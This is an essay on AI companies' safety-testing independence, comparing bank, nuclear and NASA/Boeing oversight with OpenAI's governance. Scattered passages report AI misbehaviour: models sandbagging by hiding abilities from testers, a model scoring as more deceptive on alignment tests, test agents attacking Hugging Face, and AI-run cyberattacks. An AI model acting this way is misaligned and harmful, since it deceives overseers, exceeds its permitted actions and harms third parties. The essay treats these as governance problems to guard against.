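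A budget alone may not be enough for an AI safety team, because evaluations run on the same chips as training and customer services. A team with $10 million to spend can still have to wait behind a training run. The company should therefore reserve computing power for the team as well as money, and give it priority in the weeks before a release. Some of that capacity will sit idle between tests, which is expensive. A fixed reserve can also become too small when the next model needs more computing power to run, so the company should base the reserve's size on the tests it plans.

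Caputo suggests setting aside a fund that doesn't depend on the company's growth, much as the Federal Reserve is funded by interest on its securities rather than by Congress. Staff would then have less reason to fear losing their jobs for opposing the chief executive. The fund would protect salaries better than it would protect testing, because executives could still refuse to provide the model or the chips needed to test it.

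The OCC guidelines also call for a bank's risk managers to maintain the staffing levels their work requires. This responsibility doesn't come with funding, but a safety team's head who had it in writing could tell the board that six testers are too few without seeming to just want a bigger department.

### What access the team is guaranteed

AI companies have an unusual reason to refuse the unrestricted access that internal auditors expect, because someone who steals a model's weights or learns how its safeguards work could do great harm. Gomez and colleagues divide the information an auditor might need into four kinds and show what an audit loses without each.

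Organisation charts and board minutes are fairly safe to share, and they show who is supposed to make decisions. Written procedures are somewhat more sensitive because an attacker could use them to get around a safeguard. An examiner with only these documents can judge whether the company designed its controls sensibly. To find out whether people follow the controls, the examiner needs interviews and incident records, which can be embarrassing as well as sensitive. Technical information, including weights, logs and raw test results, is the most dangerous to leak, but nobody can check claims about the model without it.

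Companies have granted part of this access. OpenAI let Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tests models for deception, examine the internal reasoning of o3 and o4-mini for a limited period, with a cap on how much it could retrieve. METR, another independent evaluator, saw only documents when it reviewed OpenAI's method for testing gpt-oss-120b, so it could recommend improvements but not confirm the results.

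These compromises make more sense for outside testers than for a company's own safety team, which already works behind its security barriers. If other researchers at the company can query an unreleased model and read its logs, it is hard to argue that the safety team is a greater security risk. The guarantee of access should list what the team receives for every release, such as training snapshots, the version without safeguards and records of internal use, and set a date for each. Without those dates, an executive can keep a promise of full access by granting it two days before launch.

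### Who may change the test plan

If executives approve the test plan, they can keep it in line with the product, but they can also drop the test most likely to cause trouble. If the safety team has sole control, nobody can make it drop a test that is no longer useful. For internal audit at large banks, the OCC guidelines give this decision to the board's audit committee, which "reviews and approves internal audit's overall charter and audit plans".

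An audit plan usually covers about 12 months. The auditors' institute requires auditors to reassess the risks at least once a year and recommends reviewing the plan every quarter, but the risks of an AI model can change faster than that. Gomez and colleagues point to Anthropic's reports on misuse of its models. In August 2025 the company described cyberattacks that people were still closely directing, and by November it had found a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work. A safety team bound to a plan from July would still have been preparing for attacks closely directed by people.

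Directors who meet every few months cannot approve each change to a test, so it makes sense to treat additions and cuts differently. The safety team should be free to add tests within its budget. Removing or shortening a test that supports a conclusion required by the safety framework should require written agreement from the head of testing, or from the board committee if the head refuses. Executives could still argue that a test is useless, but they would have to convince someone who doesn't benefit from an earlier launch.

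An emergency exception is harder to design. Under the Federal Reserve guidance, a bank with an urgent business need may use a model before anyone has validated it, as long as the bank tells the people concerned about the model's limits and considers restricting or closely monitoring its use. An AI company might release a model to a few hundred customers on similar terms. But a company that releases models every few months in a competitive market could call almost any launch urgent, so the exception should require the committee's approval and expire on a fixed date.

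### Who hears the findings without management present

The Federal Reserve's bank rules make the chief risk officer answer directly to the chief executive and also to the board's risk committee. The chief executive needs the findings to fix problems, and the committee needs a version the chief executive hasn't edited. A safety team head who reported only to directors would be more independent, but managers might stop inviting them to the meetings where they would learn about problems early.

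The requirements also try to make the committee effective. It must oversee only risk, meet at least quarterly, receive the officer's reports and keep full records. At least one member must have experience managing risk at a large, complex financial firm. The chair cannot have worked for the company in the previous three years or be a close relative of one of its recent executives.

Reporting to both the chief executive and the committee can still leave the chief executive in control. An officer who sees the chief executive every day and the committee four times a year will be tempted to settle disagreements before the committee hears of them. The rule also doesn't require management to leave the room when the officer meets the committee, so a company could copy its wording exactly and have the chief executive attend every meeting.

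The OCC guidelines offer a better model on this point because they make reporting disagreement a duty. Risk managers should tell the board or its risk committee about material risks where their assessment "differs from the Chief Executive Officer", and about significant cases in which the chief executive ignores the bank's risk framework. A risk manager who reports a disagreement is then doing what the job requires, and doesn't have to decide whether the dispute justifies being disloyal.

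An AI company should combine that duty with a private session between the head of testing and the board safety committee at every committee meeting. If the head of testing has to request a session, the chief executive will know that something is wrong. Regular sessions will often have nothing to report, so holding one doesn't signal a problem, and the head of testing can raise concerns much more easily.

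### Internal audit behind the safety team

These protections help a safety team tell the board what it has found. Directors also need to know how far they can trust the findings, and most cannot judge that themselves. Schuett argues that AI developers should set up an internal audit function for this purpose.

Schuett describes several ways evaluations can mislead. The company may never have tested for the relevant danger, or the model may behave differently outside the laboratory. The testers may play down a worrying result because they helped build the model and want to release it. A capable model might also hide its abilities from the testers. An auditor could examine how the company chose its tests, challenge a convenient reading of the results, or bring in outside attackers to find weaknesses in the company's security.

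Auditors could also check whether a company follows its safety framework. Several frameworks require a pause when safeguards are inadequate, and since a pause would be extremely expensive, the people judging the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate. Schuett would have auditors attend the meetings where people make these judgments and read the documents afterwards. He also suggests that a worried engineer could take a concern to internal audit without leaking secrets, though he admits that this isn't one of its usual roles.

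Gomez and colleagues deal with the practical side and identify four choices for a company setting up such a function.

| Choice | Main options | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The model, the systems around it, or the way people make decisions | Checks on the model are the most direct but go out of date fastest; checks on decisions last longer but can miss technical failures |
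| Staffing | Employees, an outside firm, or employees who bring in specialists | Employees may look less independent; an outside firm needs access to more secrets; a mixture takes more coordination |
| Frequency | Yearly, several times a year, after an incident, or continuously | Rare audits go stale; frequent ones take time from the safety staff being audited |
| Access | Any of the four kinds of information described above | Less access weakens the conclusions; more access increases the security risk |

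An audit should cover more than one area of a company. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had risk registers and policies for handling incidents before hackers broke into its systems in 2017, but it had failed to fix known weaknesses, so an auditor who looked only at governance might have been satisfied. At an AI company, an auditor who examined only the model could miss that anyone in the company was able to copy its weights.

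Gomez and colleagues favour mixed staffing, in which a permanent head of internal audit hires outside specialists for difficult subjects. The most sensitive material can then stay with employees. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report was somewhat similar. The company answered questions and a detailed checklist, and METR rated the strength of the evidence. A company can also start with outsiders and move the work to employees later. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with an outside firm, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

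The hardest choice for an AI company is how often to audit. High-risk areas in other industries usually get an audit once a year, but at the current pace of releases, three major models could come out between annual audits. A rapid review after an incident takes six to eight weeks but gives less certainty. The paper's sample plan sets aside 100 days, or about 20 working weeks for one auditor, for a single audit of cybersecurity evaluations. Annual audits therefore suit decision-making rules, which change slowly, while automated checks can monitor access logs continuously, though someone has to check that those automated checks work.

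### Commitment 8 of the EU code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many leading developers have signed, already encourages this kind of independence. According to Gomez and colleagues, Commitment 8 requires signatories to state in writing who is responsible for assessing how the company identifies, reduces and monitors systemic risks, the code's term for large-scale harms that the company's most capable models might cause. Signatories must also report the results of the assessment to the board or an equivalent body.

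This means a company can't use the common excuse that checking the safety process was nobody's job. The commitment lets each signatory decide how to staff and structure the work, so a company doesn't have to create an internal audit department or hire an outside firm. Two companies could both comply while giving the responsible person very different protection. If the chief executive can dismiss that person or cut their budget without the board's agreement, the report may reach the directors on time but leave out what they most need to know.

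### Delay, capture and scarce expertise

Independent checks take time. OpenAI spent six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023, and Schuett thinks internal auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its methods. Repeating the work might have taken further weeks or months. But he argues that rushing is also expensive, and cites the 9% fall in Alphabet's share price, worth about $100 billion, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

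That comparison is only partly convincing, because each week of delay costs the company money, while the embarrassing failure may never happen. Many of the harms that safety teams look for would also fall on people outside the company. Executives acting purely in the company's interest would therefore give safety teams less independence than the public needs. Schuett accepts this when he argues that regulation will eventually be necessary.

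An independent team can also come to share the outlook of the managers it checks, as risk managers in banks can. Schuett calls this a constant problem for internal auditors and recommends outside evaluators, red teams and ethics boards to complement their work. Outsiders help because they don't need the chief executive's goodwill every day, but a firm that also sells the company consulting services has a reason to avoid criticizing it.

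Few people understand both auditing and advanced AI. A company can train auditors in AI or AI specialists in auditing, and Schuett recommends doing some of each. But specialists from the company's own teams may end up examining safeguards they designed. Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before such specialists audit their former work, which is sensible but further reduces the number of people available.

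The most serious objection to making a safety team independent may be that it distances the team from the engineers. Testers need to hear about a strange result informally, before it appears in a report, and an evaluator who answers only to directors and arrives with a formal request for documents will learn less. The bank and nuclear rules suggest that this problem is avoidable. They restrict who can dismiss the checkers, set their pay or overrule them on grounds of cost, but none of them requires the checkers to work in another building or communicate only in writing. A company can impose the same restrictions while its testers and engineers share an office.

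Empirical research moderately supports the idea. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with better financial performance (Jiang, Messier and Wood 2020), a decline in perceived risk (Carcello and colleagues 2020) and better fraud prevention (Coram, Ferguson and Moroney 2008, among others). He gives the direction of these results but not their size. Well-run companies may be more likely to invest in good auditors, so the auditors may deserve only some of the credit. Managers may also perceive less risk after an audit even if the actual risk hasn't fallen.

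Some of the research is more relevant to how a team should be designed. Schuett also lists a 2016 paper by Abbott, Daugherty, Parker and Peters on internal audit and financial reporting, whose title refers to "the joint importance of independence and competence". Stoel and colleagues (2012) found that auditors' technical skill and their relationships with the people they audit both contribute to the quality of IT audits. That finding fits the bank regulators' definition of effective challenge and counts against the idea that the most distant examiner is the best one. But these studies cover accounts and ordinary computer systems, so they can't show how often an independent team would stop the release of a dangerous AI model.

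### Applying the six decisions to OpenAI

OpenAI is a useful test case because it has published more than most of its competitors about who makes its decisions, and because its board safety committee has real power. The table uses OpenAI's April 2025 framework and its reporting lines as of August 2026, with Saachi Jain, the head of safety, reporting to Mia Glaese.

| Decision | OpenAI's arrangement | What the bank or nuclear rules would add |
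|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | The chief executive appoints the Safety Advisory Group; Jain works under Glaese | Board approval before anyone appoints or removes the head of safety |
| Pay | The framework has no rule for safety staff | Yearly approval by the board committee, with no reward for meeting launch dates |
| Budget and computing power | The chief executive provides resources for testing | A superior who can put safety ahead of cost and schedule |
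| Access | The board committee can demand information; the framework has no list of what testers must receive | A right to everything the tests require |
| Test plan | The advisory group can ask for more evidence, but leadership can decide without it | Approval of the plan by directors |
| Private hearing | The framework doesn't require Jain to meet the committee alone | A duty to tell directors about disagreements with the chief executive |

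OpenAI falls short on all six, though less badly on access than on appointment. Its committee comes closer to meeting the bank rules. It deals only with safety and security, its chair, Zico Kolter, comes from outside the company, and Paul Christiano has the kind of specialist experience that the Federal Reserve requires of at least one member of a bank's risk committee. The weakness is in the link between these directors and the people who run the tests. Caputo noted in 2024 that the board depended for its information on groups whose members the chief executive had chosen.

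The July 2026 merger made one of the remedies harder to apply. Glaese is responsible for research as well as safety, so under the nuclear rule OpenAI would have to show that she, or someone above her, can in practice override the schedule when Jain's team needs more time. Moving the whole team out of research would solve this but would give up the early involvement that OpenAI wanted from the merger. OpenAI could instead keep the merged organisation and give the committee control over Jain's removal, pay and minimum budget.

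The easiest first change would be a private session between Jain and the committee. It needs no new staff and delays nothing, and Kolter could put it on the agenda of the next meeting. The directors could use it to ask how many testers Jain has, what the testers were unable to see, and who last changed their plan.

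## What NASA and Boeing show about overruled engineers

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in the autumn of 2026. He explained why on 3 October in an essay in *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to NDTV Profit, he had helped draft the company's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches.

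Robinson objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, finding out what goes wrong and improving the safeguards. He argues that it guarantees a failure every so often, and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him calling his former colleagues smart and hard-working. He thought they lacked experience with dangerous technology. In three and a half years he had met no colleague who had kept aircraft flying safely or run a nuclear reactor, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Un angajat OpenAI responsabil de siguranța chatboților demisionează*.

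David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants and busy airports, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he gives the example of an airline mechanic who sleeps badly and ticks the wrong box without endangering the flight.

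In a statement quoted by Mint, OpenAI replied that it doesn't let its models' abilities outrun its safeguards, and that it will pause training or withhold a model if it has to. It had just held back GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelling the release on 28 September. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model did poorly on alignment tests and was more deceptive. Safety tests at OpenAI can therefore stop a launch, but that doesn't answer Robinson's main point, because a company can reject one bad model and still depend on discovering most problems late.

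Robinson is probably right that AI companies have a lot to learn from older industries. But spaceflight and aviation had the layers he describes, and people still died after managers overruled engineers or never heard from them. Official investigators have detailed how this happened at NASA and Boeing.

### Challenger: the night before the launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, but rubber stiffens in the cold, and the morning was very cold. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against the launch, but their own managers reversed the advice within about half an hour, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger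 Accident*.

The forecast for launch time was 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest earlier launch, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C) and gas had leaked past a seal. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, wanted the launch decision to be an engineering decision, so he asked his colleagues to involve Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering. On a conference call that began at 8:45 p.m., Lund recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F.

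Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster project, disliked the recommendation. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager, said he was appalled by it but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that the rule might delay the shuttle until April. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal specialist, had to admit that he couldn't quantify the danger. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the leak on the cold flight had been much worse, but he had no further data.

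Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw that they weren't persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, said a management decision was necessary and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision. Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

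Lund later told the commission why he had changed his mind. Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening the engineers had to try to prove that the booster would fail, and they couldn't. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out in the hearing that no such proof was possible, since damaged seals had held on earlier flights. An AI safety team is in the same position if executives will delay a release only when the team can show that the model will do harm. Like Boisjoly, the team can usually show only that the model is outside the range of what anyone has tested.

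Lund was the person best placed to hold firm. He represented the engineers, but he was also an executive at Thiokol, whose customer, NASA, was on the call. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer". Mia Glaese, who is in charge of both research and safety at OpenAI, is in an uncomfortably similar position.

### Who never heard the objection

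The people with authority over the launch didn't know about any of this. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, had decided not to take the matter higher, although his deputy had advised him to alert Arnold Aldrich, the manager of the shuttle programme. Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 that night and discussed the ships that were to recover the boosters from the sea. Mulloy didn't mention the dispute with Thiokol, which he regarded as settled at his level. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched had he known. Hindsight may have influenced his testimony, but he should have had the chance to decide.

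NASA also had safety staff whose job was to catch such problems. After many hours of testimony, the Rogers Commission noticed that no witness had mentioned them. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the telephone conference, and none sat on the team that made the final decisions during the countdown.

NASA's safety staff lacked an independent reporting line. At Marshall Space Flight Center, the director of reliability and quality answered to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw hardware development. There were also too few safety staff. NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had two employees working on the shuttle's reliability and quality, one for a quarter of their time and the other for a tenth.

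With more people, they might have spotted the pattern. The O-rings in these joints had been damaged or leaked on only one of the first nine shuttle flights, but on more than half of the flights from the tenth onwards. Mulloy had waived a formal launch restriction, imposed because of O-ring damage, for six flights in a row. His superiors didn't know the restriction existed.

The commission mostly blamed poor communication and management at Marshall. *Power to Explore*, a history of the centre, says this interpretation "has dominated discourse about Challenger". The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a more troubling one in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that engineers and managers had largely followed the rules, but had accepted a little more damage after each safe flight until it seemed normal. If she is right, a better way to report concerns to senior managers would have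 helped less than the commission hoped, because people don't report what seems normal to them.

After the accident, NASA created a headquarters safety office whose head reported to the agency's administrator, as the commission had recommended. The office remained in place, but it had no direct authority over safety staff at the space centres. Those staff still depended on the centres and the shuttle programme for their funding.

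### Columbia: three requests for pictures

Seventeen years later, on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia about 82 seconds after launch and struck the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day but couldn't tell how much damage it had done. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February, and NASA convened the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. The board counted three separate requests for pictures of the wing, which military satellites or telescopes might have taken, but none of the requests produced a picture.

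Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, tried to find out who had a formal "requirement" for the images, but she did not ask the engineers assessing the damage. She found nobody, and NASA withdrew its request to the Defense Department. The engineers learned that they would have to show a mandatory need for the images, which they could not do without the images themselves. As with Challenger, they had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to establish that it was safe. Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", but he didn't send it because he was unwilling to bypass his superiors.

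Ham also helped prepare a later flight, which NASA might have had to delay if foam turned out to be a serious danger. The board did not blame Ham or any other individual, which seems fair, because NASA had made the same people responsible for the schedule and for deciding whether a hazard was worth investigating.

The refusal clearly restricted testing. The engineers could still analyse the impact, but without the most useful evidence, and they relied partly on a computer model built for debris hundreds of times smaller. The pictures might also have helped save the crew. A NASA study requested by the board found that sending the shuttle Atlantis to rescue them would have been difficult and risky, but feasible if managers had known about the damage early enough.

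The board recommended an independent technical authority, a body of engineers that would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and would alone be able to waive them. It would decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this arrangement, Mulloy could not have kept waiving a launch restriction on his own boosters.

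NASA set up a version of this in 2005 and loosened it a year later, giving much of the work back to engineers at the space centres but keeping their funding separate from the projects they checked. NASA projects still have technical authorities outside the project's chain of command, and a formal procedure for taking disagreements to more senior managers.

In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because of doubts about foam. Michael Griffin, the administrator, heard their reasons and overruled them. They put their dissent on record but did not appeal further, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely, though that doesn't prove Griffin was right. The engineers had no veto under the reform, but they did get a hearing, so Griffin at least knew what risk he was accepting.

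### Boeing: certifying your own employer's aircraft

Some Boeing engineers check the company's aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States and has delegated parts of this work for decades. The FAA used to appoint such engineers individually, and they reported to it. In 2009 Boeing adopted the present system, in which the FAA authorises a unit within the company. Boeing chose and managed the unit's members, who numbered around 1,500 by the time of the 737 MAX crashes.

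The arrangement saves money. In 2019 the FAA's acting administrator told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Boeing's engineers also knew the aircraft better than most government inspectors could, just as an AI company's testers know its models. But an engineer who decided that a part did not comply with the rules had to give that bad news to the people who controlled his or her career.

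Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US House transportation committee found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated, and judged the result catastrophic. At least four of the engineers authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency.

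Boeing had evidence of the pressure on these engineers before either crash. In an internal survey in November 2016, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. A survey like this can't show how many decisions the pressure changed. The fear of reporting may be the more serious problem, because when engineers are afraid to report pressure, Boeing's managers and the FAA have no reason to think anything is wrong.

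Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each member of the unit at a maker of large airliners and assign its own advisers to the members. The members may speak to the FAA directly. A supervisor who harasses or threatens them to influence their work breaks the law and can face a civil penalty. The act also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. Meanwhile, shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety.

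The law dealt with appointment and access, but Boeing still paid the engineers. In 2021, before the new approval rule took effect, the FAA interviewed a small sample of the unit, 32 of roughly 1,400 members, and about a third described problems with their independence. An expert panel required by the law then conducted a much larger review and reported in February 2024, with 27 findings and 53 recommendations.

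The panel credited Boeing with reorganising the unit so that ordinary managers had fewer chances to interfere. But it found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings used to decide who is laid off in a downturn. It also found that senior managers' view of the company's safety culture differed from what other employees said, and that some employees doubted they could report a problem without being punished for it.

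Later events suggest that the doubts were reasonable. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million against Boeing, partly over an allegation that an employee outside the unit had pressed one of its members to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. The member had already decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The proposed fines also covered hundreds of other alleged violations, yet they totaled a small fraction of the price of one airliner. The reform is still law and gave the FAA something to enforce, but engineers were apparently still under the same kind of pressure three years after Congress passed it.

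### How well the comparison fits AI

One objection to comparing language models with aircraft is that aviation has settled standards. Under the FAA's rules for airliners, a catastrophic failure must be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean a chance of less than one in a billion per flight hour. Nobody can calculate a comparable probability that a model will help someone build a weapon or will deceive its operators. AI companies also set their own thresholds and can change them.

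Aerospace differs less from AI than it seems to, because the engineers were overruled on questions that no standard covered. NASA had no launch rule for the temperature of the booster joints, so Mulloy could accuse Thiokol of inventing one. Columbia's engineers had no agreed test for how much foam damage was too much. Safety teams at AI companies usually lack such standards, so they need more protection than an aircraft inspector who can point to a written limit. The burden of proof also matters, and a company can decide well before a launch that it will wait if evidence is missing, even if it can't yet say how much risk is acceptable.

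AI companies also work much faster. Boeing took about five years to get the 737 MAX certified, and NASA held its main readiness review around two weeks before each launch. Major AI models have been appearing every few months, and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol the day after it cancelled another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. A procedure that takes three months to resolve a disagreement would be useless at that pace. Raising an objection can be quick, though, and the Thiokol engineers' objection could have reached Aldrich in one telephone call.

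The best argument Robinson's opponents have is that AI companies can correct mistakes quickly. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it within hours, whereas NASA could not bring Challenger back after launch. When mistakes are small and quickly visible, releasing a model and fixing it may teach a company more than another month of tests. The argument doesn't apply to irreversible harm, or once someone has stolen the model's weights or the company has published them.

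An engineer in Boeing's unit can take a problem to the FAA, which can refuse to certify the aircraft. In the United States, no agency has to license a frontier model before its release. Six companies promised to "self-police" AI development after talks at the White House in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. CursDeGuvernare describes the pledge as non-binding. Robinson told WBOI that government could make redundancy an expectation. Boeing's record suggests that this would help less than he may hope if the company still controls the inspectors' pay. A tester at an AI company is in a weaker position than Boeing's engineers were even before the 2020 law, because nobody else has to approve a release if the chief executive and the board both reject the tester's objection.

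The comparison is weakest on timing. Keeping Challenger on the ground would have protected its crew from the O-rings for as long as the delay lasted, but an AI model can do damage before anyone proposes to release it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and Sam Altman called the attack the company's "most severe" incident to date, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. OpenAI afterwards paused part of the training of its latest models. Even a fully independent power to block launches would not have prevented the attack.

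NASA learned something similar in 1967, when a fire killed three Apollo astronauts during a launch-pad rehearsal. Managers had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous because the rocket contained no fuel. An AI company could take the equivalent precaution by requiring separate approval to start a dangerous evaluation and letting the people watching it stop it on suspicion. When OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity test, they saw no need to stop the test. If they had been required to justify continuing, they would have stopped it until someone could explain what the agents were doing.

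## How leadership restricts testing, and what each restriction costs

Managers at Morton Thiokol overruled their engineers' finding. Leadership can also keep a safety team from making a finding at all, as NASA's managers did when they turned down requests for pictures of Columbia's wing. This is harder to fight because the team has no evidence of a danger it was kept from investigating. An executive seldom has to ban a test to prevent it. Keeping a launch date or refusing a request for chips can have the same effect, and each decision may look reasonable.

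To test a model properly, a safety team needs time, computing power, the right versions of the model, monitoring while the tests run, contact with people outside the company, and the freedom to choose what to test and to record and publish the results. Leadership can restrict any of these. It can also weaken testing indirectly by changing the pass mark after results arrive or by breaking up the team.

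| What leadership cuts | How it shows | Possible good reason | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | The model reaches testers late but the launch date stays put | Automated tests are faster, or the model has changed little | Did the team finish the work it had planned? |
| Model versions | Testers get an early snapshot, or only the version with safeguards | The final version is almost the same | Did anyone measure the difference? |
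| Computing power | Requests for chips wait or fail | Chips are scarce for everyone | Do product teams get the same answer? |
| Subject matter | Staff may not study a particular danger | Another team covers it, or the law limits the data | Who covers it, by name? |
| Monitoring during tests | Nobody reads the logs until a test ends | The model is too weak to do damage | Who judged that, and when? |
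| Contact with outsiders | Staff need permission to consult a specialist | The information would help an attacker | Is it dangerous, or only embarrassing? |
| Writing and publishing | Lawyers or managers edit the findings | Errors, personal data or dangerous instructions | Does the original still exist? |
| Pass mark | The threshold changes after a bad result | The test was faulty | Would a good result have led to the same change? |
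| The team itself | Its members move to other groups | They will work closer to the engineers | Does every duty still have an owner? |

### Less time

OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 is an unusually well-documented case of hurried testing. The release was the first major opportunity to apply the company's new rules on catastrophic risks. According to a Washington Post investigation carried by the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders set the launch date, and testers completed the evaluations in one week despite employees' complaints. The company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

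OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", but admitted that the launch had been stressful and promised more time in future. A member of the Preparedness team said that a week had been enough, but that they would not want to do it that way again. The team had rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had also agreed with executives that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

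GPT-4o is a borderline case because a week of testing may still have been enough to support the conclusions. The fallback was a good idea because it let executives keep their launch date even if the newest version failed. The hurry may have harmed the analysis more than the testing, since the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

The promise of more time doesn't seem to have lasted. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. The word "reckless" came from someone who was testing the models at the time. OpenAI told the Financial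 Times that automation had made its evaluations faster, and it referred another reporter to its updated Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's answer has some merit. GPT-4 was a bigger step from its predecessor than most later models have been, and software can finish in hours some tests that people once ran by hand. But automation can't shorten a trial in which volunteers spend weeks planning laboratory work with a model's help, and it doesn't give testers more time to think about a strange result. An outsider can't judge the testing by the number of days alone, and would need to know which tests OpenAI had planned and which of them it finished.

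Short tests can still stop a launch, as the cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra showed.

### What a tenth of the runs can show

Suppose a model fails once in every 1,000 runs on average, for example by giving a dangerous answer that its safeguards should have blocked. Each run then has a 99.9% chance of going well. If the runs don't affect one another, the chance that 300 runs all go well is 0.999^300, or about 74%, so a team that does 300 runs has only about a 26% chance of seeing the failure. With 3,000 runs, it has about a 95% chance.

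In practice the team doesn't know the failure rate and has to work backwards from a clean result. It asks how high the rate could be before a clean result became very unlikely, and usually draws the line at 5%. The 95% upper bound is therefore the rate *p* at which *n* runs would all go well only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *n* is large, *p* comes to roughly 3 divided by *n*.

| Independent runs | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate if none appears |
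|---|---|---|
| 300 | 26% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% |

Suppose a team can finish 300 runs a day and finds no failures. If an executive cuts the test from ten days to one, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, even though the model is no more dangerous. If customers then use it a million times in the relevant way, there could be up to about 10,000 failures under the new bound, compared with about 1,000 under the old one. The company can truthfully announce in both cases that its testers found no failures, so a report should always give the number of runs.

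More chips could make up for the lost days here, because automated tests can run in parallel. But the runs also need to be independent, which more chips can't ensure. A team that asks ten questions 300 times each gets 3,000 results, but mostly learns how the model handles those ten questions. The arithmetic also depends on testers recognising failures, and on the model behaving the same way in tests as it does with customers.

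### Testing a different model

Even when testers have enough time, the company may give them a different model from the one it releases. The Financial Times also reported in 2025 that OpenAI often tested earlier snapshots instead of the final version. OpenAI replied that the two were practically identical. That may well be true, and a company can check with little work by repeating a sample of the tests on the final version. If it hasn't done so, the upper bound applies only to the snapshot, not to the model its customers use.

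In 2022 Microsoft went further and tested an early version of GPT-4, which its reviewers had not approved, on Bing users in India without telling them. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which found that the trial had bypassed a safety board set up jointly by OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the trial.

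When the story came out in 2024, Microsoft denied using any OpenAI model in India. It later confirmed that some users had seen results from an early version of GPT-4. The trial was one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's board to briefly dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

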